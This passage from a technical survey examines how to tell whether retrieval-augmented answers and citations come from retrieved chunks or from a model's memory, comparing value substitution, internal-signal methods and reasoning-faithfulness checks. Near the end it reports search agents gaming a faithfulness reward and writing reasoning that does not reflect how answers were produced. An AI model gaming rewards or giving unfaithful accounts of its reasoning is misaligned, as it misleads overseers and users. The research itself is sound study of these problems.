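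The same components had some effect on HotpotQA, where the model had to cite every necessary document and no others. Multiplying the components' outputs by 1.2 raised the success rate on 6,808 questions from 0.1% to 2.4%. The share of correct answers also rose, from 55% to 64%, which suggests that citing and answering may not be separate processes. Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produces its answers, so they could not measure how much the two processes overlap.

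Recovering a missing citation doesn't make it faithful, since Llama may still have recalled "Kampala" from memory.

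## Did the answer come from the chunks or from the model's memory?

Suppose the generator in the bridge example learned the opening date during training. With no chunks in the prompt, it gives "1932" a probability of 0.88. With all four chunks, the probability is 0.90, as before. Removing the entire context now lowers the probability by only 0.02, so A and B have Shapley values of 0.01 each, and their leave-one-out scores are still zero.

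These figures show that the generator didn't need the chunks, but not that it ignored them. It may still have copied the date from A, even though it could have produced the date from memory.

### Replacing the fact

Value substitution makes the chunks contradict the model's memory. An experimenter changes "1932" to "1962" in both A and B and asks the question again. If the generator answers "1962", the date came from the chunks. If it still answers "1932", that date came from memory, because no chunk contains it any more.

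The method goes back to Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021), in *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*. In one of their examples, they changed a text to say that the United States declared war on Taiwan in 1917, and the model still answered "Germany". They used only questions that the model had answered correctly from the unedited text, and summarised the results as a memorisation ratio:

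M = original answers / (original answers + substitute answers)

They trained versions of the language model T5 to answer questions from one retrieved chunk. On questions from the training set, the ratio rose from below 15% for the smallest models to at least 50% for the largest, with 11 billion parameters. The type of answer mattered too. When they replaced a date or number with text, such as a person's name, the model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions like those it had trained on.

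Much of this was memory of the training questions. One model had a ratio of 29.5% on those questions but 1.5% on new questions whose answers had not appeared in training. Adding edited chunks to the training data cut the 29.5% to 2.6%. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) reports ratios below 3.6% on one dataset and below 8.5% on another for a model trained to read several chunks at once. How often a model ignores its context therefore depends heavily on its training.

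A low ratio can also mean that the model had no memorized answer to give. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out that the ratio is not very informative for questions whose original answer the model may not have memorized.

### How often do cited answers come from memory?

Abbas and colleagues applied value substitution to answers with citations. They gave six models 800 questions from ASQA, with five retrieved chunks per question, and looked for answers containing a number that also appeared in the chunks. They replaced that number throughout the chunks and asked the same questions again.

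In one case, the chunks were altered to date the first iPhone to 1967, and the model wrote that Apple had released it on June 29, 1967. This answer is false but came from the chunks. In another case, the altered chunks dated the Seljuk Empire to 1866, but the model answered "1037", the original date, and cited two of the chunks.

| Model | Answers from memory | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 6 of 498 | 1.2% |
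| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 27 of 417 | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38 of 456 | 8.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35 of 426 | 8.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 56 of 420 | 13.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 70 of 446 | 15.7% |

Larger Qwen models relied on memory more often, but the evidence comes mainly from the smallest and largest models, since the 3B, 7B and 14B models have overlapping confidence intervals. Llama did so nearly twice as often as the Qwen model closest to it in size, so size is not the only influence. In the four models above 1.5B, 89% to 100% of answers from memory included a citation, about the same as for answers from the context.

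The rates cover only answers with a number that the researchers could change, usually a date. About 70% of ASQA answers qualified. In two other datasets, with longer explanations or lists of names, only 16.5% and 21.8% qualified, and the tests found four and three answers from memory. Abbas and colleagues also discarded 19–24% of the records because the new answer contained neither the original number nor the changed one. Nobody knows whether those answers relied on memory more or less than the rest.

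Adding worked examples to the prompt also raised the rate for Qwen2.5-7B, from 5.4% with none to 12.6% with four. The number of retrieved chunks made no clear difference.

### The larger the edit, the more the model resists

Abbas and colleagues varied the distance between the true and false dates. The second column of the table applies each setting to the bridge.

| Change to the date | Bridge example | Memory rate, Qwen 7B | Memory rate, Qwen 14B | Objections by Qwen 14B |
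|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2–5 years | 1935 | 4.6% | 8.5% | 43 |
| 18–40 years (default) | 1962 | 8.2% | 13.3% | 140 |
| 120–200 years | 1790 | 16.3% | 17.6% | 193 |

The memory rate for the 7B model more than triples from the top row to the bottom, although the questions are the same. The test therefore measures, in large part, how readily a model accepts a false date. Abbas and colleagues acknowledge this and call the quantity "resistance to contradicting evidence". They think the smallest edits come closest to testing where an answer came from, because rejecting an absurd date is good judgement.

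The last column counts answers in which the 14B model repeated the planted date, gave the date from its memory and disputed the source. When the chunks put the last season of *Jersey Shore* in 2029, the model gave that date but warned of a possible error. At the default distance, such answers made up a quarter of the 14B model's records. The 7B model produced one and Llama produced five.

Answers that state both dates count as coming from the context, because they include the planted date. Leaving them out would raise the 14B model's memory rate from 13.3% to 20.0%. Neither figure is obviously right, since these answers draw on both sources.

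### A date left in the title

An earlier version of the experiment changed the text of the chunks but not their titles. A chunk titled "2016 Summer Olympics" might then give the year as 2029. A model that answered "2016" could have taken the year from the title, but the test counted the answer as coming from memory.

The mistake emerged when people judged a sample of answers without seeing the automatic labels. They disagreed with 18 of 97 labels, and 15 of those disagreements involved titles. Abbas and colleagues then changed the titles too, and excluded questions that contained the number. The rate fell from 18.7% to 8.2% for Qwen2.5-7B, from 12.4% to 6.5% for the 1.5B model and from 22.3% to 15.7% for Llama. Anyone using value substitution should search the entire edited prompt for the original value before running the model.

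After the correction, three new judges each assessed 120 answers from the 14B model. Their majority verdict agreed with the automatic label in 82.8% of cases. In 18 of the 20 disagreements, the automatic label was context and the judges' verdict was memory. In 15 of those 18, the model had repeated the planted date while objecting to it. The agreement supports the program's classification of the answers, but it can't validate the assumption behind the test, because the judges saw only text and couldn't observe where the model got the date.

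### Detecting memory without changing the chunks

Value substitution requires editing the chunks and generating a second answer. A detector that worked on the original prompt would be easier to use, so Abbas and colleagues compared ten candidates on the same claims, using the substitution results as the correct labels. The table shows each method's AUROC, averaged over the six models (0.5 is chance).

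| Method | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|
| Difference between token probabilities with and without context, at the disputed number | 0.789 |
| Change in entropy without context, at the disputed number | 0.788 |
| ConSens, which compares the whole statement with and without context | 0.699 |
| Sufficiency, as in SelfCite | 0.674 |
| Likelihood of the whole statement with and without context | 0.669 |
| Leave-one-out, sum over chunks | 0.615 |
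| Leave-one-out, largest single score | 0.613 |
| Necessity, as in SelfCite | 0.594 |
| Entailment model | 0.514 |
| TrustMargin, which weighs memory against retrieved evidence | 0.462 |

Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability across tokens, and it is near zero when one token gets almost all of it. The two best methods use only the disputed number. Averaging over a whole sentence mixes in a dozen other tokens, most of which would be equally likely wherever the number came from.

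ContextCite, which fits a simple model to the effects of random removals, scored 0.507 in a test on Qwen2.5-7B alone. Leave-one-out scored 0.541 on the same claims, so both were close to guessing. Both methods compare chunks with one another and aren't designed for this task. A chunk can be the most influential in the prompt even if the model would have given the same answer from memory.

The results for the best methods are somewhat optimistic because the researchers specified which number to examine. In ordinary use, a detector would have to check every number in the answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, checking every number lowered the AUROC from 0.760 to 0.668. The detector ranked the right number first in 51% of answers, compared with 26% by chance.

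### Knowing the answer and using the chunk

The best detectors have a more basic limitation. A simple version of the contrast compares the log-probability of the disputed value *v* with and without the context:

contrast = log p(v | C, Q) − log p(v | Q)

In the original bridge example, this difference is 2.20. In the variant where the generator knows the date, it is ln 0.90 − ln 0.88 = 0.02, so a detector would attribute the second answer to memory. But this is the same calculation as removing the entire context, and the generator may still have copied the date from A.

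On the five larger models, the detector learned little from the chunks. Entropy without any context had an AUROC between 0.683 and 0.833, and the change in entropy when the context was added had almost the same range, 0.697 to 0.833. Entropy with the context present was, on its own, close to guessing. Entropy measured without the chunks shows how confident the model already was, and confident models resist edits more often, but it can't show whether the model used the chunks.

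Abbas and colleagues checked whether Qwen2.5-7B could answer from memory by asking it the questions without the chunks. It produced the original number for 220 claims but not for 205.

| | Claims | Kept the original number after the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Model could give the number without chunks | 220 | 29 (13.2%) |
| Model could not | 205 | 6 (2.9%) |

The model was more than four times as likely to answer from memory if it had memorized the number. Even so, it followed the edited chunks for 191 of the 220 memorized numbers. The AUROC fell to 0.651 for those 220 claims, where a detector would be most useful. It was 0.812 for the other claims, but that figure is very uncertain because only six of those answers came from memory.

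### Why did the entailment check fail?

The entailment model was supposed to detect when the chunks didn't support an answer. Abbas and colleagues attribute its failure to post-rationalisation, because a citation chosen to match the answer will pass a check for support.

This argument is sound for ordinary prompts, but it can't explain the failure in their test, where the edited chunks contradicted every answer from memory. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited chunks contained the answer's number in none of the 35 cases from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers from context, so the task should have been easy for the entailment model.

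Instead, the checker gave answers from memory a higher average support score (0.329) than answers from the context (0.214). Given only the cited chunks, it had an AUROC of 0.532. Searching those chunks for the answer's number would have scored about 0.98, going by the percentages above. The experiment therefore shows mainly that the checker failed to detect a changed number, and trying three more entailment models didn't help.

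Abbas and colleagues don't establish why. One possible reason is that entailment models also rely on memorized facts. In this test, the answers from memory were usually true and the answers from context were false by design, so the checker might give "the iPhone came out in 1967" a low score even when a chunk supported it. Testing the same checker on invented facts, which it can't have learned, would help settle this.

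A better checker would catch the contradictions in the edited prompts, but it wouldn't do as well on ordinary ones, where the chunk and the model's memory usually agree. The researchers could test their explanation directly by scoring the original answers against the original chunks, using the substitution results only to label each answer as coming from the chunk or from memory. If the explanation is right, even an excellent checker should do little better than guess.

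### When is it worth flagging a citation?

A system could use an imperfect detector to mark doubtful citations for readers to check. Whether this helps depends on the costs of the two possible errors. Let a false flag cost 1 and a missed answer from memory cost *c*. If a share *p* of the flags are right, the average gain per flag is

p × c − (1 − p) = p × (1 + c) − 1

This is positive only if the precision *p* exceeds 1/(1 + c). With equal costs (c = 1), more than half of the flags must be right. No model in the study reached that level. The best, Qwen2.5-14B, had a precision of 0.45, so 55 of every 100 flags were false alarms.

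But weighting the two errors equally is hard to defend, because a false alarm makes someone reread a sound source, while a missed case leaves a reader with a misleading account of where the answer came from. If a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, the required precision falls to 0.25, and the same 100 flags produce a gain of 3 × 45 − 55 = 80. At this ratio, Abbas and colleagues found that flagging reduced the weighted total of errors by 32.1% for the 14B model, 7.4% for the 1.5B model and 2.9% for Llama, with no reduction for the other three models.

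The best result they report is a 46% saving for the 14B model, with a miss weighted five times as heavily as a false alarm and 35% of claims flagged. One in five of this model's scored claims came from memory, so flagging every claim would already have saved 20%, and the detector adds the other 26 percentage points.

For a single disputed answer, running value substitution directly makes more sense. It requires only one more answer from the model and shows whether the chunks can override the model's memory.

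### Does false text reveal what happens with true text?

Even with better detectors, value substitution tests the model only on false chunks, but people want to know where an answer came from when the chunks were true.

The test can err in both directions. The generator might normally copy the date from A but reject "1962" because it conflicts with the date it memorized, and the test would wrongly attribute the original answer to memory. Or it might normally recall the date from memory but follow the chunks when they contain the unexpected "1962", and the test would wrongly attribute the original answer to the chunks. A measured rate of 8.2% is therefore neither an upper nor a lower limit on how often answers come from memory in ordinary use.

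Wu, Wu and Zou (2024) report a case in *ClashEval* that shows the first error can occur. They asked GPT-4o for the maximum daily dose of a drug. Without a document it answered 20 mg, and with an accurate document it gave the correct dose, 30 mg, so it must have used the document. When they changed the dose in the document to 45 mg, it answered 45 mg. When they changed it to 300 mg, it went back to 20 mg. Not following the absurd dose doesn't mean that it had ignored the correct one.

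Across about 1,300 questions and several models of that time, Wu and colleagues found that models followed a document less often when its value was further from the truth and when they were more confident in their own answer. The wording of a false claim also matters. In *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026) told Qwen2.5-7B either that the grass was "definitely purple" or that this was an unverified rumour. The model followed false claims worded this confidently in 90% of prompts, and those worded as rumours in 14%. A substitution test might therefore give different results for an encyclopedia article and a cautious news report, even if the model had read both.

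Real documents usually correct a model's mistakes instead of introducing new ones. For *Studying Large Language Model Behaviors Under Context-Memory Conflicts With Real Documents* (2024), Kortukov, Rubinstein and colleagues collected questions that models got wrong without a document, then gave the models a real text containing the right answer. One model had answered that Nikola Tesla contracted malaria in 1873, but the correct answer in the text was cholera. With the text, three models repeated their wrong answers in only 0.1% to 6.2% of cases, depending on the model and dataset.

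These low rates suggest that models accept true corrections more readily than false edits. But confidence may also explain the difference, because a model is probably less sure of an answer it has wrong, and models follow the context more when they are less confident. Kortukov and colleagues also found that a model was more likely to keep a wrong answer if that answer appeared somewhere in the text. In the bridge example, a generator that misremembered the date as 1936 might keep that date because D appears to confirm it.

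Conflicts of any kind may also be less common in practice than in experiments. *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Hagström, Marjanović and colleagues, 2024) compared artificial test sets with web pages retrieved for real fact-checking claims. In one artificial set, 97% of the texts written to support a claim contradicted what Llama 3.1 8B remembered. The paper describes such conflicts as rare in retrieved text, which more often failed to settle the question. Half of the retrieved texts took no clear position or contained too little evidence.

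Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026), in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, object in principle to conflict tests because these tests mix up where an answer came from with how a model resolves a disagreement. They trained a classifier on the internal states of models that had only memory or only context to draw on. When both sources contained the answer, the classifier attributed 87.1% of answers to the context. There is no independent record of the true source in these cases, so the figure's reliability depends on the classifier's. Still, it is consistent with the substitution test, in which Qwen2.5-7B followed the chunks for 87% of the numbers already in its memory.

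Some evidence also suggests that conflict between the context and the model's memory changes the process inside the model. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier research in which components that favoured the context in one test favoured memory in another, after only a slight change in the degree of conflict. If so, a model may process a false date in its context differently from a true one.

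One way to avoid the conflict is to change the wording of a fact while keeping it true. Longpre and colleagues tried this by replacing names with equivalent ones, such as "Simon Peter" for "Saint Peter". Their model gave the original name more often than it did when the replacement was false. That doesn't prove it was relying on memory, because it could have read "Simon Peter" and written the more familiar name. An answer of "Simon Peter" would be better evidence that the model used the text, if it rarely uses that name without the text.

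In the bridge example, an experimenter could add a true but obscure detail to the date in A, such as the hour of the opening ceremony, after checking that the generator can't supply it on its own. If the new answer includes the hour, the generator must have used that sentence in A, though the year could still have come from its memory.

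## What do internal signals and intermediate reasoning steps add?

When a test changes the prompt, it records only the generator's input and output. Anyone with the model's weights can also record the calculations in between, which might show whether "1932" came from chunk A or from the model's memory. Many newer systems also write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text is available without the weights.

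### Attention weights

When the generator writes a token, its attention heads gather information from earlier tokens. Each head gives every earlier token *i* a weight aᵢ and adds up vectors in proportion to the weights:

output = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ, where aᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Here sᵢ measures how well token *i* matches the head's query, and vᵢ is a vector calculated from token *i*. The weights add up to 1, but a weight of 0.6 on "1932" in chunk A doesn't mean that this token is 60% of the reason for the answer. The weight leaves out vᵢ, which may be close to zero, and later layers may not use the head's output. In the higher layers, the vector at "1932" also contains information from the tokens before it.

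Jain and Wallace began a long dispute about these weights in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. They tested simple recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time. According to *Improving Prediction Performance and Model Interpretability through Attention Mechanisms* (2023), they found that the words with high attention weights were often not those that gradients marked as important. They also searched for very different sets of weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. If a model could attend to D and still answer "1932", its attention to A would be a poor explanation of that answer.

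Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied that this search had detached the weights from the parameters that compute them. In a real model, the weights can't be set freely for one text, because the same parameters produce the weights for every text. *A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) adds that the artificial weights performed less reliably than the learned ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention could be one explanation among several.

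Their reply weakens the argument from alternative weights, but it doesn't show that a high weight means the model used a word. Deletion tests check this more directly. Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and measured how soon the model changed its decision. *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) reports that attention weights predicted importance better when each was multiplied by its gradient.

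*Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found similar evidence in a language model told not to use a certain word. In the cases where most failures occurred, the forbidden word in the instruction received an average attention weight of 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it didn't. The paper concludes that attention shows where the model routes information but doesn't directly show whether the model uses it. This fits the ContextCite tests, in which attention did well on one model and badly on another.

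### MIRAGE: from answer tokens to chunks

A gradient measures how much the output would change if one input vector changed slightly. *Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Qi, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) uses gradients in a two-step method called MIRAGE.

**Find the answer tokens that depend on the context.** For each token of the finished answer, MIRAGE compares the generator's probabilities for all possible next tokens with the context (P) and without it (P′):

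KL(P ‖ P′) = Σₜ P(t) × ln( P(t) / P′(t) )

In the bridge example, "1932" has probability 0.90 with the context and 0.10 without it, so its divergence is at least 1.76. MIRAGE selects tokens whose divergence is at least one standard deviation above the answer's average. If the other four tokens of "The bridge opened in 1932" have divergences between 0.01 and 0.10, this threshold is about 1.1, and MIRAGE selects only "1932".

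**Trace each selected token to the context.** MIRAGE finds the token that the generator would have written without the context, perhaps "1930". It then calculates how sensitive the gap between the two probabilities is to each context token *j*:

aⱼ = ‖ ∇ⱼ ( p("1932") − p("1930") ) ‖

Both probabilities here come from the prompt that includes the context. MIRAGE, for example, keeps the top 5% of context tokens and cites the chunks that contain them.

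The method needs two forward passes, plus one backward pass for each selected token, which can be much less computation than removing every sentence in turn. However, the selection threshold is relative, so if the generator had memorized the date, the largest of the five divergences could still exceed it even though all five would be tiny. Gradients also measure the effect of small changes, so A and B may both get low values when each can substitute for the other.

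Qi and colleagues compared MIRAGE's citations with human judgments of whether a document supported an answer, and found that they agreed in 83.4% of 1,144 examples across five languages. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters reached 84.2% with English translations and 68.0% without them. On longer answers, where an entailment model judged the citations, MIRAGE's citation F1 for Zephyr 7B was 45.6, compared with 30.6 for the model's own citations. For Llama 2 7B, MIRAGE's score was only slightly higher, at 27.6 compared with 26.0.

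Both tests measure support, so they show that MIRAGE's citations are plausible. To argue that the citations are also faithful, Qi and colleagues discuss individual cases. In one, the model wrote that entering a code on a keypad can prevent false alarms, but according to the document, the code stops the siren once it has started. The entailment model and the model's own citation both pointed to this document, while MIRAGE cited nothing.

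Qi and colleagues count this as a success because the document doesn't support the sentence. But the sentence looks like a misreading of the document, and a contributive method should find a chunk that the generator misread. The generator may have written the sentence without using the document, or MIRAGE may have failed to detect the document's influence. Deleting the document and rescoring the sentence would help show which.

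### LEA: can the chunks' vectors build the answer's vectors?

*LLM Embedding-based Attribution (LEA)* (Fayyazi, Zuzak and Yang, 2025) uses hidden states, the vectors that represent tokens inside the model. It checks whether an answer token's vector is linearly independent of the question's vectors, meaning that no sum of their multiples can produce it. It then repeats the check after adding the retrieved text.

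| Independent of the question | Independent of the question and chunks | Source according to LEA |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Internal knowledge |
| Yes | No | Retrieved text |
| No | No | Question |

For one software vulnerability, LEA attributed 61% of the answer to the retrieved text, 13% to the question and 26% to internal knowledge.

These percentages come from layer 0, the vectors that enter the first attention layer. In the three models tested (from the Llama, Mistral and Gemma families), word position is added later, inside the attention heads, so the same token always has the same layer-0 vector. Different tokens usually have independent vectors. LEA therefore comes close to checking whether each answer token also appears in the chunks. "1932" would count as retrieved because A contains it, even if the generator had produced the date from its own parameters. Later layers don't help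 because their vectors all become independent, so LEA would attribute nothing to the chunks.

A refined version skips common words, as well as tokens that the context didn't make more likely. This adds some evidence of dependence, but any increase in probability is enough for a token to be kept. The rise from 0.88 to 0.90 in the variant where the generator knows the date would be enough.

Fayyazi and colleagues tested LEA on 500 serious vulnerabilities from 2016 to 2025. A simple cutoff on its percentages distinguished answers based on the right description from answers based on generic text or no text, with 93% to 97% accuracy depending on the model. When they supplied a different vulnerability's description, the model usually followed it, and LEA's percentages looked almost the same as for the right one. This is reasonable for a measure of where words came from, but a high score therefore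 doesn't indicate that an answer is correct.

### ARC-JSD: comparing whole distributions

Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Attributing Response to Context*, return to removing one sentence at a time. Leave-one-out looks only at the probability of the token that the generator wrote. Their method, ARC-JSD, compares the probabilities of all possible tokens, then adds up the differences over the answer:

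score(c) = Σⱼ JSD(Pⱼ ‖ Pⱼ′)

JSD(P ‖ P′) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(P′ ‖ M), with M = ½ (P + P′)

Pⱼ is the distribution for answer token *j* with the full context, and Pⱼ′ is the distribution without sentence *c*. The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) lies between 0 and 1 bit per token, whereas the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can grow without limit when a token's probability falls to nearly zero.

If A is the only chunk with the date, removing it lowers the probability of "1932" from 0.90 to 0.10, which gives a JSD of at least 0.53 bits. If removing D leaves "1932" at 0.90 but moves the remaining 0.10 from "1936" to "1930", D's leave-one-out score is zero, while its JSD is 0.10 bits. ARC-JSD therefore detects influence on answers that the generator assigned some probability but didn't give. Its scores are never negative, though, so a sentence that made the answer less likely also gets a positive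 score.

When the prompt contains both A and B, removing either one changes nothing, as with leave-one-out. Two copies of the date would therefore produce the same low scores that Li and colleagues attribute to an answer from memory or to irrelevant retrieved text. This undermines their proposal to flag an answer as "low-evidence" when every sentence scores below 0.02 bits.

Li and colleagues tested the ranking on three datasets with Qwen2 and Gemma 2 models of 1.5 to 9 billion parameters. They counted a method as accurate when it picked a sentence that the dataset labels as evidence. ARC-JSD improved accuracy by about 10.7% on average over ContextCite, MIRAGE and a third method that uses internal signals. The labels show which sentences support the right answer, so the result doesn't establish that ARC-JSD is better at finding the sentences a model used.

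They also report speed-ups of up to three times, but the amount of computation depends on the length of the context. MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, has about 94 sentences of context per question. If each sentence is removed in turn, the model has to read roughly 94 × 93, or 8,700, sentences. ContextCite's smallest setting uses 32 prompts, each with about half the sentences, for a total of about 1,500. With 256 prompts, the total is about 12,000.

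### Locating the heads and layers

Li and colleagues then apply the same comparison inside the model. They take the output of one attention head or feed-forward layer (a layer that processes each token's vector separately) and convert it directly into probabilities for the next token. This technique, the logit lens, treats an intermediate result as if it were the final one. They do this with the full context and again without its highest-scoring sentence:

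score(component) = Σⱼ JSD(Pⱼ from the component, full context ‖ Pⱼ′ from the component, sentence removed)

The highest-scoring attention heads were mostly in the upper layers, and the highest-scoring feed-forward layers were in the middle and upper ones. In Qwen2, which was trained on a lot of Chinese text, the logit lens showed some words of the answer "A mosquito has two wings" in Chinese before they became English in later layers.

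A high score means that a component's output changed when the sentence was removed. Researchers have to interfere with the component to find out whether it affects the answer. Switching off the ten highest-scoring heads shifted the answer's distribution by 2.23 on average, compared with 1.53 for ten random heads. The random result had a standard deviation of 0.76, so some random sets probably had as large an effect.

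In another experiment, researchers weakened the top five heads and feed-forward layers in Qwen2 7B whenever these seemed to push the model away from its answer. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contradicted the correct information even though the attributed context contained that information.

| Change to Qwen2 7B | Hallucinations | Factual F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.4% | 76.1 |
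| Top five components weakened | 8.2% | 75.9 |
| Five random components weakened | 12.7% | 69.4 |

The comparison with random components is good evidence that the located ones matter for these errors, but it covers only 200 HotpotQA questions, so the improvement is about ten answers. It also doesn't show that the components carry facts from the chunk, since weakening a component that only affects how readily the model gives a definite answer could have the same result.

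### When the answer's own text hides a source

All of these methods keep the earlier part of the answer fixed while they score the next token, which causes problems when the answer contains a chain of reasoning. Suppose the user asks how old the bridge was in 1939, and A is again the only chunk with the opening date. The generator answers, "It opened in 1932, so it was seven years old in 1939."

| Part of the answer | Probability with A | Probability without A | Leave-one-out score |
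|---|---|---|---|
| "1932" | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.20 |
| "seven" | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.01 |

"Seven" stays likely without A because "1932" is already in the answer, and the generator only has to subtract. The score of 0.01 accurately measures how much A still matters once the answer contains the date, but a user who clicks on "seven" to see its source would probably conclude that it has none. Scoring the whole answer avoids this mistake but no longer explains a single statement. Having the generator write a new answer without A would also show that "seven" depends on A, although the new answer could differ in other ways.

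### How CAGE follows the chain

Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, propose a method called CAGE that traces influence through the generated text:

1. Use any attribution method to score the effect of each prompt sentence *and each earlier answer sentence* on every answer sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero, and divide the rest so that the scores for each answer sentence add up to 1.
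3. Multiply the scores along every path from the prompt to the statement of interest.
4. Add up the paths that start from the same prompt sentence.

Suppose that "It opened in 1932" gets 0.8 of its influence from A and 0.2 from the question. The statement about the bridge's age gets 0.7 from "It opened in 1932", 0.3 from the question (which supplies 1939), and nothing directly from A. Direct attribution would give A a share of zero, but CAGE includes A's influence through the earlier statement, so A's share is 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 and the question's is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44.

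For longer chains, a matrix W holds all the direct scores. W² then contains the paths with one intermediate sentence, W³ those with two, and so on:

total influence = W + W² + W³ + … = W(I − W)⁻¹

I is the identity matrix. The series always ends, because later sentences can't influence earlier ones.

Walker and Ewetz added CAGE to five attribution methods and tested it on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They blanked out prompt sentences from the highest-ranked to the lowest and measured how quickly the original output became improbable. On arithmetic problems, CAGE did better than direct attribution in all 40 comparisons, by 16% on average. On multi-step questions and a task of repeating facts from a list, it did better in all 40 further comparisons, by 11% on average. Some of these differences were tiny, such as 0.184 against 0.185.

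The 40% average gain in the paper's abstract comes from a different test, which added irrelevant sentences to the arithmetic problems and counted how many of the necessary sentences received roughly equal shares of the credit. An explanation scores well on this test if it matches a person's idea of the solution, whether or not the model depended equally on every necessary sentence.

CAGE's simplifications can also lead it to credit sources that did not contribute to an answer. If the generator had written "The bridge is a steel arch that opened in 1932", C might account for 0.4 of the influence on that sentence. CAGE would then give C 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 of the credit for the bridge's age, even though the age has nothing to do with the design. Scoring single tokens would reduce this problem but take more computation.

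CAGE also cannot credit parametric memory, because the shares it assigns to the prompt always add up to 1. If the date was already stored in the generator's parameters, the prompt would still receive all the credit. Walker and Ewetz describe the graph as an abstraction, not a reading of the model's internal computation.

### Does written reasoning match the evidence?

Search agents write long chains of this kind, alternating between reasoning, searching and reading the results before they answer. *Beyond Correctness* (Xu et al., 2025) checked three links in these chains: whether each search follows from the reasoning before it, whether the next reasoning step uses the retrieved text, and whether the final answer appears in the last reasoning step. A language model judged the first two links, and a text search checked the third. The table shows results on HotpotQA for agents trained mainly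 on whether their final answers were right.

| Agent | Correct answers | Search follows from reasoning | Reasoning uses retrieved text | Answer appears in reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.3% | 81.7% | 56.4% | 77.4% |
| Search-R1, with a reward for format | 43.6% | 82.7% | 23.6% | 12.2% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 80.8% | 58.6% | 91.2% |
| DeSA | 42.4% | 25.6% | 16.0% | 48.5% |

The agents are about equally accurate, but their written reasoning differs greatly. The version of Search-R1 with a format reward often went straight from one search to the next without discussing what it had found. It kept searching until it reached the limit and then had to answer. If the percentages cover the same questions, at least seven in ten of its correct answers did not appear in the reasoning just before them. The agent must have taken those answers from the retrieved text or from memory.

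Xu and colleagues then trained Search-R1 with additional rewards for faithful reasoning, a method they call VERITAS. In the version that rewarded the use of retrieved text, the share of reasoning judged to use it rose from 60.8% to 69.7% on average over seven datasets, and correct answers rose from 43.1% to 44.7%. They used the same small model to supply the reward and judge the improvement, so the agent may partly have learned to write reasoning that this model scores highly. When they applied this reward from the start of training, the share rose further, to 76.6%, but correct answers fell back to 43.3%, which they describe as gaming the reward.

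These measures compare texts with one another. Reasoning can repeat a chunk accurately and lead sensibly to the answer even if the answer was already determined before the reasoning was written. An experimenter could test whether the reasoning affects the answer by changing "1932" to "1930" in it and letting the generator continue. If the bridge's age in 1939 changes from seven to nine in the answer, the written step affects the answer. If it stays at seven, the number came from another source, such as chunk A or memory.

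Khan and Bhuyan point out that an agent can cite the wrong chunk even when it describes its search accurately, and can cite the right one despite careless reasoning.

### What a causal test inside the model could settle

Most of the internal methods need open weights, so people who use a commercial model over the internet can't apply them. Feeding the commercial model's answer into an open model doesn't solve this. Qi and colleagues avoided it because the open model might never have written that answer. ARC-JSD can rank sentences without looking inside the model, but it needs the probability of every possible token, which commercial services rarely provide.

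Attention, gradients and the logit lens only suggest what to test, even when the model's weights are open. Activation patching, which van Dort and Heuss used for citations, would be a stronger test for answers. If copying one head's output from a run with A into a run without A raised the probability of "1932" from 0.10 to 0.50, that output would be enough to restore half of A's effect.

We would learn much more about the process from such a result than from a leave-one-out score for A. It might still be unclear whether the head carried the date itself or a signal that made the model rely on a date already weakly stored in its weights. Patching the same head from a run in which the date in A is "1962" would help distinguish these two explanations, because only a head that carries the date should make "1962" more likely.

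Components can also substitute for one another, just as A and B can. Switching off one head might change nothing because another supplies the same information, so an experimenter would also have to test heads in combination.
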